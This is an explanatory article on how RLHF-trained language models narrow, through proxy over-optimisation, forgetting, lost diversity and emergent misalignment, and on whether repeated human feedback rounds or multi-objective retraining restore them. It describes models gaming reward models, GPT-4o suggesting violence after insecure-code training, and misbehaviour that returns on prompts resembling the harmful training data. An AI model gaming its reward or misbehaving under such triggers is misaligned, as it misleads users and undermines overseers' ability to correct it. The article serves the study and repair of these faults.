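# Repeated human feedback and multi-objective retraining as ways to recover a narrowed AI model

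## What does it mean for a model's behaviour to narrow, and what would count as recovery?

Training a language model hard on one signal can narrow it, so that it gets better at whatever the signal measures and worse in other ways. For example, it may start to flatter its users or lose a skill that nobody was testing. The two broad ways to repair such a model by further training are to train it on fresh human judgements of its answers, collected in repeated rounds, or to retrain it on several objectives at once. Whether either works depends on what went wrong and what counts as recovery, and both questions require some idea of how a chat model is made.

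### From text predictor to chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words). At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers therefore train the base model on example prompts paired with good answers, which it learns to imitate.

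The next two stages make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers to a prompt, with higher scores for the kinds people preferred. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more probable. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Later pipelines have more stages and far more data, and many add rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is correct.

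The model in training is called the policy. It gives every possible answer *y* to a prompt *x* a probability, π(*y* | *x*). The reward model's score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward: what people want from the answer, which nobody can compute directly. The two rewards agree fairly well on answers like the ones people compared, but they may not agree on other answers.

For that reason RLHF usually includes a penalty that holds the policy near its starting point. Training then looks for the policy that makes this objective as large as possible:

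$$J(\pi)\;=\;\bar{r}_{\pi}\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here r̄_π is the average proxy reward *r*(*x*, *y*) of the policy's answers, and π_ref is the reference model, a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. One estimates it, in nats, by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the difference between the log probabilities the two models give them. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers to a prompt, and the trained policy splits it 90 to 10. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though practitioners talk about it as one.

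The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives the policy that maximises the objective:

$$\pi_{\star}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When the penalty β is weak, a small difference in reward can therefore make one answer almost certain. If one answer in the earlier even split scores 0.1 higher than the other, its share rises from 50% to 52.5% with β = 1, to 88% with β = 0.05, and to more than 99% with β = 0.02.

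Reinforcement learning of this sort is on-policy, meaning that the policy learns from answers it has just produced. Ordinary SFT is off-policy, since the examples come from people or from another model. The textbook's appendix *Definitions* explains that researchers working on preference data use "on-policy" a little more loosely, to include answers from a slightly earlier version of the same model. On-policy training tends to stay close to the starting point even without a KL penalty, because it can only strengthen answers that the policy already gives with some probability. Several recent recipes omit this penalty. The developers of GLM-5, a 2026 open-weight model, removed it to speed up learning, and those of Kimi K3 also do without it, as Lambert reports.

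### Four kinds of narrowing

Developers intend some narrowing. They want good answers to be reliable and bad ones rare, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, and that means fewer kinds of answer. Narrowing becomes a problem when training removes or distorts something worth keeping, which it does in at least four ways.

One problem is over-optimisation of a proxy, in which training continues after increases in the proxy reward have stopped improving the true reward. A typical result is a model that gives long, confident answers because the reward model gives them high scores, although they are no more helpful. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Because the fault is in the reward measure, an over-optimised policy also scores well on new prompts when the reward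 model is the judge.

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a model loses earlier abilities as it is trained on something new. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a specialised coding model that adds program code after its response when asked who was the president of the United States.

A loss of variety shows only when a model answers the same prompt many times. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. Stories from two of the finished models beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons but were about 63% less varied in meaning.

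The last kind is emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after narrow training. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to suggest violence as a way to make quick cash after researchers trained it only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) takes this experiment as its starting point.

One training run can cause several of these at once, but they can also occur separately. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on thirteen data sets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured misbehaviour and ability separately. Their misbehaviour score runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst attainable). Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 scored almost the same, 0.220 for the larger and 0.217 for the smaller. But the larger model gained 1.3 percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following,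 while the smaller lost 5.9. Recovery would mean correcting the misbehaviour in both models, and also restoring lost skills in the smaller one.

A model can forget old abilities without a faulty reward. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a small model mathematics, science questions and tool use, training some versions with SFT and others with reinforcement learning using a right-or-wrong reward. At the same level of new skill, the SFT versions had lost much more of their old ability. SFT involves no reward to exploit, so over-optimisation did not cause this loss, and a better reward model would not have helped.

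Variety is the least obvious case because it can collapse even when the reward is correct. Ordinary monitoring misses the loss because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains, the collapsed outputs are of high quality on everything that training measures. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. Keeping a second-best answer available does not raise that average, and when several answers are equally good, the average is the same however many of them survive. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) saw this in small models whose reward could not tell certain outputs apart. The policies settled on a single output from each group of equally rewarded outputs unless a KL penalty was applied, in which case they kept the reference model's proportions. A developer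 could therefore cure over-optimisation by replacing a flawed reward model with a perfect one and still have a model that keeps producing the same story.

Dierking and colleagues found that a repair can reverse one kind of loss while leaving a related one mostly in place. They trained models towards one side of questions about cultural values, such as individual choice against duty to the group. The models came to favour that side by default and became worse at taking the other side when prompted to. Further training purely on recognising which answer expressed which view restored much of the models' ability to take the other side, but left the default mostly unchanged.

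The boundaries between the four are not fully settled. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, mention forgetting as one partial explanation of emergent misalignment, with narrow training erasing the good behaviour that earlier training instilled. If that is right, remedies for forgetting should also help with some misbehaviour.

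### Four tests of recovery

A narrowed model has recovered when it passes all of these tests:

1. The unwanted behaviour is gone.
2. The lost abilities are back.
3. The model still has the skill that the training was supposed to teach.
4. The repair holds on prompts that resemble the old training.

Kaczér and colleagues used separate tests of this sort to compare ways of preventing emergent misalignment during training. They checked whether each method stopped the broad misbehaviour, and whether the model could still learn harmless tasks, learn the narrow task and give coherent answers. A KL penalty stopped the misbehaviour but also kept the model from learning the narrow task. Mixing in randomly chosen ordinary examples let the model learn, but it only partly stopped the misbehaviour and made the answers less coherent. A single score would have ranked the two methods without showing that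 they had different shortcomings.

The first test needs a broad set of questions, because a model can look clean on questions that don't cover what changed. Many studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight questions. When Domingues and colleagues trained their models on insecure code, the rate of bad answers to those eight averaged 0.00 across the models, but discriminatory answers rose by 18% of the maximum possible increase.

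For the second test, Harmon and colleagues recommend counting how many questions the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and how many changed from wrong to right. An ability score of 82 both before and after training could mean that nothing changed, or that the model lost ten points on some questions and gained ten on others. Those gains would not make up for the losses, because knowing one fact does not replace knowing another. The counts also need to be corrected for guessing, since two models that answer yes-or-no questions at random will show "forgetting" on a quarter of them.

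A model can also stop showing an ability it still has. Li and colleagues found that their small models mostly kept unrewarded information through training, even where it no longer affected their decisions. That may make an ability easier to bring back, but the test for recovery is what the model does, so a skill it never uses does not count as restored. The test also covers variety, measured over many answers to one prompt, though some of the variety in a base model consists of mistakes. On one programming benchmark, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the lost variety came from narrowing among correct answers, and recovery does not require restoring the rest.

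The third test distinguishes repair from damage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the word "lobotomy" for an intervention that removes the bad behaviour along with the skill. The test is difficult to apply to the paper's models, which had learned to be reckless financial advisers, because recklessness was both the skill to preserve and part of the misbehaviour to remove. No treatment in the paper both improved behaviour substantially and kept the narrow skill. When the learned skill is itself bad, the third test can only apply to any legitimate competence that came with it, such as writing code that runs.

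Developers are most likely to leave out the fourth test. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports models that behave well on the standard questions after a repair but misbehave when the prompt shares some feature with the harmful training data, such as a request to format the answer as Python code. Ordinary evaluations don't include such prompts.

An invented example shows how the tests work together. A company trains a chat model to write database queries, using examples that include a lot of careless code. The model learns to write queries, forgets some general knowledge and begins to give reckless advice. The company tries two repairs. All scores are out of 100, higher is better, and the company has set its pass marks in advance.

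| | 1. Good behaviour, ordinary prompts | 2. General abilities | 3. Database queries | 4. Good behaviour, prompts like the old training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 90 | 75 | 75 | 90 | – |
| Starting model | 98 | 82 | 42 | 98 | 80 |
| Narrowed model | 60 | 58 | 88 | 42 | 62 |
| Repair A | 99 | 82 | 87 | 68 | 84 |
| Repair B | 92 | 77 | 76 | 91 | 84 |

Both repairs average 84. Repair A scores better on three of the four tests and would probably look better in a presentation, but it fails the fourth test badly. That failure matters because the company built this model to write database queries, so most of the prompts it receives will resemble the old training. Repair B loses some skill in every area but passes all four tests.

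The starting model's row shows what happens if the company goes back to the version it had before. This undoes all the harm and raises the average from 62 to 80, but the query score falls from 88 to 42. The company is left with its original problem, a model that cannot write queries. Going back may still be sensible, particularly if the skill was not worth much, but it gives up on the training and fails the third test.

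### Two families of repair

A reward model is only as good as the human comparisons it was trained on. As training changes the policy, its answers drift away from the ones people compared, and the reward model's errors account for more of the score. Repeated human feedback, or iterated RLHF, therefore works in rounds. In each round, developers sample answers from the latest policy, ask people to compare them, retrain the reward model with the new comparisons, and train the policy against it. If the policy has learned a trick that earns a high score, the trick turns up in the next batch of answers, where people can mark it down.

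Multi-objective retraining changes what training rewards by combining several signals, most simply as a weighted sum. These might include a reward model for helpfulness, a program that checks mathematical answers and a term for predicting ordinary text. InstructGPT's developers added next-token prediction on pretraining text to the RLHF objective to fix drops in performance on standard language tests. The last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined checkable rewards for reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. When objectives conflict, the best outcomes lie along a Pareto front, the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Developers have to choose a point on it, usually by setting the weights. They can also combine multi-objective retraining with repeated human feedback, using several objectives in each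 round.

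## How does a round of human feedback correct a model, and why repeat it?

A round of human feedback can correct flaws that appear in a model's current answers. Training then changes those answers, so developers repeat the process.

### One round, step by step

A round begins with developers sampling two or more answers to each of a set of prompts from the current policy and asking people which is best. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four answers at a time to get more than one comparison from each reading of a prompt. The researchers asked for choices because people struggled to give consistent numerical grades, but choices were noisy too. On four-way comparisons, where guessing would produce 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labellers only 38%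 of the time on one task and 46% on another.

The developers then fit the reward model to these choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\;=\;\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big)}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln *P*(chosen answer beats rejected answer). The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Only differences count, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The formula also assumes that one consistent scale lies behind the choices.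 This rules out preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024, *The Importance of Online Data*).

Finally, reinforcement learning trains the policy against the reward model. After subtraction of the KL penalty, the reward for one answer is

$$R(x,y)\;=\;r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and its average over the policy's answers is the objective *J*(π) introduced earlier. If β is 0.1, an answer that the policy now gives eight times as often as the reference model did loses about 0.21 points. The reward model makes this stage affordable, since it can score far more answers than people could. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments, 60,000 human labels guided training on two million sampled answers.

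A round of human feedback can correct a learned trick, such as padding, only if some answers show it more than others. When people tend to choose the answers with less padding, the reward model learns to give padded answers lower scores. If every answer to a prompt contained the same padding, the reward model could learn nothing about padding from people's choices.

### The loop, with and without a reward model

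Iterated RLHF repeats these steps. In the outline given by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, it runs as follows:

1. Start with a policy π₀, usually the model after SFT.
2. In round *k*, sample pairs of answers from the latest policy, π₍ₖ₋₁₎.
3. Ask people to choose between the answers in each pair.
4. Combine the new choices with those from earlier rounds.
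5. Train a new reward model on the combined choices.
6. Train a new policy, πₖ, against that reward model with a KL penalty.
7. Return to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is complete.

Developers can keep all the old comparisons or only the newest, and they can average the reward models from several rounds. They can start each round's training from the previous policy or from the original SFT model. Continuing from the previous policy saves work, but it may carry forward bad habits that later training cannot remove. Restarting from the SFT model discards those habits, so only the human comparisons accumulate from round to round.

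Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)\;=\;\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\star}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;+\;c(x)$$

where *c*(*x*) depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so *c*(*x*) cancels out. The policy's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward model, and DPO trains the policy directly on people's choices by minimising

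$$-\ln\,\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}\;-\;\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

Here *y*⁺ is the chosen answer, *y*⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implied chance that a person prefers the chosen answer is still only 53%. To reach 73%, training has to multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by about 22,000. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a small change in each token's probability is enough, such as a 5% increase per token over 200 tokens.

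Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons. Iterated DPO samples new pairs of responses from the latest policy, has a labeller choose the preferred response in each, minimises the loss on the new pairs and repeats. The labeller is often another model, which is cheaper and faster than asking people. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) points out that the method then inherits any bias in the labelling model.

### Why one round runs out

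Ordinary noise causes part of the problem. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus a random error, and the true reward and the error have equal variance. Training that selects high-scoring answers then also selects errors that happen to raise the score. If both follow a normal distribution, an answer that scores two points above the mean on the proxy has, on average, a true reward only one point above the mean. Half of the apparent gain is lost, but the true reward still rises with the proxy, so this kind of noise cannot explain why the true reward eventually falls.

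The fall comes mainly from answers unlike the ones people compared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show how this could cause the drift towards long answers. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that the errors are concentrated at the top of the scale, among the kind of answers that successful training produces. The answers people compared came from an early model and rarely deserved a high score, so the reward model has seen few examples of what separates a good answer from an excellent one.

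Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for the point at which a reward model becomes unreliable. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. The test is lenient because both reward models were trained on the same mixture of answers and judgments from the same pool of raters, so their scores would not reveal a mistake they shared.

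Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters, and its score counted as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies and recorded both scores. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

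$$R(d)\;=\;d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where π_init is the policy before reinforcement learning and the logarithm is natural. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and this β has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward climbs at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. Larger reward models had a lower β, while α hardly changed. The formula is a good fit with no derivation behind it, and it fails very close to *d* = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep climb.

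The true reward peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β*d*, and returns to zero at *d* = exp(α/β). With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.3, it peaks at about 3.1 near *d* = 10.3 and returns to zero near *d* = 28. If the developers retrain the reward model on new comparisons and this lowers β to 0.25, the peak moves to about *d* = 20.1 and rises to about 5.0.

| Distance *d* | True reward, β = 0.3 | True reward, β = 0.25 |
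|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 10.3 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 20.1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 28 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

The better reward model makes little difference early in training, but at *d* = 20.1 it more than doubles the true reward. A developer who tested the two reward models only on lightly trained policies might therefore conclude that the new comparisons were not worth the money.

In this account, a stronger KL penalty cannot replace a better reward model. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving so far from its starting point that the true reward fell a long way, but it did not improve the true reward at a given distance. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Lambert views the penalty more favourably, writing that a higher one reduces over-optimisation at a given distance.

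Dropping the reward model does not remove the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. The formula matched the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### How much can more rounds add?

Gao and colleagues extended their formula to repeated rounds. Suppose a policy covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each with a reward model trained on answers from where the policy now is. Each round then starts again at the steep beginning of the curve and contributes (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)). Adding up *k* such rounds gives

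$$R_k(d)\;=\;d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

The gain from *k* rounds over a single round is β*d* log *k*. With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.3, one round covering *d* = 10.3 would reach a true reward of 3.1, and four rounds covering the same total would reach 7.4. The gain comes entirely from the β term, so repetition reduces the loss from unfamiliar answers but not the loss from ordinary noise.

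This is too optimistic to use as a forecast. It makes the gain grow without limit as the rounds become shorter and more numerous, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. It also assumes that α and β stay the same, so improvements are as easy to find in the tenth round as in the first. When Wolf and colleagues ran the loop in a controlled setting, the gains shrank over successive rounds.

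A newer result concerns the number of comparisons, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that *M* comparisons can support when the policy may move at most *K* nats from its starting point:

$$\text{gain}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

With *M* comparisons, moving the policy further than about log *M* nats brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Collecting more comparisons without letting the policy move doesn't help either. In tests with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human raters, the best achievable reward closely followed the square root of log *M*, as predicted. This growth is very slow. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the best achievable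 reward by about 12%.

The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a budget of log *M* nats does not apply to it directly. More importantly for iterated RLHF, the proof assumes that developers choose which answers to compare before they know anything about the rewards. Repeated rounds deliberately break that assumption, because each round compares answers from a policy that earlier comparisons have improved. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work. Their result shows that a larger batch of the same kind of data adds little, which is a reason to collect a different kind.

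### Early uses of the loop

Ziegler and colleagues had already built the loop in 2019, with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They collected comparisons throughout training, pausing it when the labellers fell behind, and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting afresh with all the labels so far. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's answers. The policy without fresh comparisons often wrote inaccurate summaries. On two simpler tasks, continuing a text in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, fresh comparisons made no real difference. Those tasks needed only about 5,000 comparisons, so the model may have had little left to learn from later rounds.

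In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made the loop routine, updating their reward models and policies roughly every week and giving the new policies to their crowdworkers to talk to and compare. The workers preferred the resulting models. The data also improved, because better policies supplied the high-quality answers that earlier comparisons had lacked. The team also ran a controlled comparison that held the amount of data fixed, which makes it harder to attribute the gain to a larger data set.

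Meta trained the chat version of its open model Llama 2 in successive rounds. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the reward models improved as preference data accumulated, which allowed progressively better chat models. This history alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fresher comparisons and how much from having more of them. Companies later applied the same idea to feedback from their products' users. The main objection throughout has been cost. Lambert lists cost and the need for comparisons of the current model's own answers as the two main challenges in collecting preference data.

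### Fresh answers or fresh judgements?

Each new round supplies both answers from the latest policy and human judgements of those answers. Recent theory helps to separate the effects of the two with the concept of coverage, which describes how well the answers in the training data represent those a good policy would give.

Song and colleagues compared DPO, which trains on a fixed data set, with RLHF, in which the policy samples its own answers during training. DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only under a very strong condition called global coverage, which requires the ratio π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*) to stay below some constant for every answer and every possible policy. If the data set contains nothing like a given answer, the DPO loss does not reliably limit that answer's probability, and training can raise it by accident. RLHF needs the condition only for policies within a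 limited KL divergence of the reference model, because it measures the divergence on the policy's own answers and penalises it.

In that analysis, however, the reward model still learns from a fixed set of human comparisons, so the advantage comes only from fresh answers. Song and colleagues confirmed that some of this advantage requires no new labels. They added a KL penalty, measured on fresh unlabelled answers, to DPO, and this beat DPO alone on summarisation and general chat.

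Fresh judgements enter with Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, who analysed iterated DPO. In their account, each round moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more answers of the kind that matter and teaches more per comparison. With a large enough batch, the error shrinks exponentially in the number of rounds. Let *C* measure how poorly the starting policy covers the target, *D* the distance between them and ε the error the developers will accept. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the numbers of comparisons needed are

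$$n_{\text{fixed}}\sim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^{2}},\qquad n_{\text{rounds}}\sim\max\!\left(\frac{D^{2}}{\varepsilon^{2}},\;C\ln\frac{D}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

For example, with *C* = 1,000, *D* = 4 and ε = 0.1, fixed data would take about 100,000 comparisons and repeated rounds about 3,700. Those numbers are invented, and the theory covers a simplified class of policies and a labeller who reports the true preferences. It also requires a first batch of roughly *C* comparisons. If a narrowed model almost never produces the behaviour that people want back, *C* is enormous and the early rounds contain almost no examples of that behaviour.

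Kim and colleagues also ran the comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. On AlpacaEval, an automated test of answer quality, the starting model won 32.0% of its comparisons after a correction for length. Three passes over one fixed batch raised that to 41.3%. Three rounds with fresh answers gave 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%, overtaking the fixed-batch result in the second round. Scores on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning also ended slightly higher than they started. A single unchanging reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment is good evidence for fresh answers but does not measure how much fresh human judgement would add.

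Their work also shows that repeating rounds can easily weaken the KL penalty by mistake. A method called REBEL measures the penalty in each round from the previous round's policy, whereas iterated DPO measures it from the original reference model. If the reward stays the same, the effects of REBEL's rounds multiply, and after *K* rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(*K r*/β). Ten rounds with a penalty of 0.5 are then equivalent to one round with a penalty of 0.05. In the earlier example, that penalty turned an even split between two answers into 88 to 12 when their scores differed by 0.1 points. Each round may seem like a small change, but the policy ends up giving almost only its highest-scoring answer. In the chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the accumulation was still improving in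 the fifth round, at 44.1%, although the gap is small.

### When people can revise the objective

All of this assumes that a reward model could in principle learn the true reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when the objective leaves out things people care about, and whether being able to change the objective helps.

In their model, the world has several attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. A machine receives a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes and maximizes it. One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of the attributes' squares cannot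 exceed 100.

Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement are at 1 each and diversity and well-being are at 7 each, for a utility of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards them, utility first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. The proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which leaves utility at 14.1, lower than at the start.

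The loss stops there because pushing diversity below zero would free no more resources. The general theorem drops this limit by assuming that lowering any attribute always frees something for the others, and that at least one neglected attribute can fall very far. It also assumes that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, which holds, for instance, when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the last. Under these conditions the machine can always raise the proxy a little by taking more from a neglected attribute, so it keeps doing so. The gains shrink while the losses keep growing. If the neglected attribute can fall far enough, utility eventually drops below any given level. Choosing different attributes for the proxy or a different optimisation algorithm does not prevent this.

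Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person look at the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the machine off. This is not enough by itself, because between two checks a machine could do enormous damage to a neglected attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy. In the worst case, the only safe response is to switch it off immediately. Replacing the proxy begins to help once they assume the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces neglected attributes only where this serves the proxy. The person should then build the proxy from the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources they use. As long as the world changes little enough, any gain on this proxy is also a gain in utility. The person can repeat this with a new proxy each time, and utility keeps rising until the most valuable attributes in the proxy and outside it are worth the same.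 This requires that the machine change the world slowly compared with how often the person checks, and that it not interfere with the checking.

Iterated RLHF is a close parallel, because each new reward model is a revised proxy and the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves between revisions. The theorem can also serve as an argument for limiting optimisation in general, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) classifies it that way. However, some of the theorem's assumptions fit language models better than others.

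The assumption that resources are scarce is only partly true. A model cannot include every detail in a short answer, but it can be polite without being less accurate. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests, while their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. The larger models therefore kept at least some neglected abilities as they improved. Unlimited loss also describes ordinary training poorly, because training stops after a finite number of steps, usually well before the proxy reaches its maximum.

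Efficiency is the more doubtful assumption, and the expected benefit of revision depends on it. Training a neural network can change behaviour that doesn't affect the reward, and a model may forget a skill without gaining anything in return. Raters also know less than the person in the theorem, who sees the state of the whole world at every check. Raters see only pairs of answers to a sample of prompts. If none of those prompts requires a forgotten skill, the comparisons won't reveal its loss, however many rounds the developers run.

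Raters can also misjudge the answers they do see. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models, including those trained on fresh comparisons, became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source text. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. More rounds with the same labellers would have taught the reward model to predict judgements based on that shortcut more precisely.

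## Do repeated rounds rescue a model that has already over-optimised?

Rescuing an over-optimised model requires new comparisons that teach the reward model to stop rewarding a trick, then training against the improved reward model that removes the trick from the policy. Wolf and colleagues tracked iterated RLHF through rounds in which the policy had already over-optimised. They wanted to know whether repeating the process cures over-optimisation, postpones it, or leads to a cycle in which each new policy exploits a new flaw in the reward model.

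### Four rounds with a simulated rater

The policy was a 410-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of small open models. The researchers first trained it with SFT on AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for testing RLHF methods. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger "gold" reward model replaced the human raters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, while the proxy reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs.

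Each round used new comparisons on 1,000 instructions and 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. Every 300 steps, the researchers used both reward models to score the policy's answers to 2,000 new instructions. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. Each repetition took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, plus 18 hours of scoring.

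The KL penalty was very weak, so it did little to prevent over-optimisation. With β = 0.0001, a policy that had moved 200 nats from its reference lost only 0.02 points of reward. In the first round, true reward collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the policies that restarted from the SFT model kept a positive true reward at those distances.

Gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Average scores hid part of the problem, because the highest-scoring answers have the most influence on training, so the researchers compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the mismatch grew again once the policy had moved well past the answers in the preference data. More rounds extended the range over which the reward model was reliable, but each new reward model still became unreliable beyond some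 point.

### Which comparisons and reward models to keep

Wolf and colleagues tried training the reward model on only the newest batch, on a fixed-size sample from all batches, and on all the data. Using all the data worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, that meant 4,000 comparisons, against 1,000 for the other methods. A sample of 1,000 from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest 1,000, so most of the advantage seems to come from having more data.

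The researchers also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging the models' weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest reward model alone.

This was a weaker result than Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had obtained from a single round. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and combined the scores *r*₁ to *r*₅ in three ways:

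$$r_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{cautious}}=r_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_i)$$

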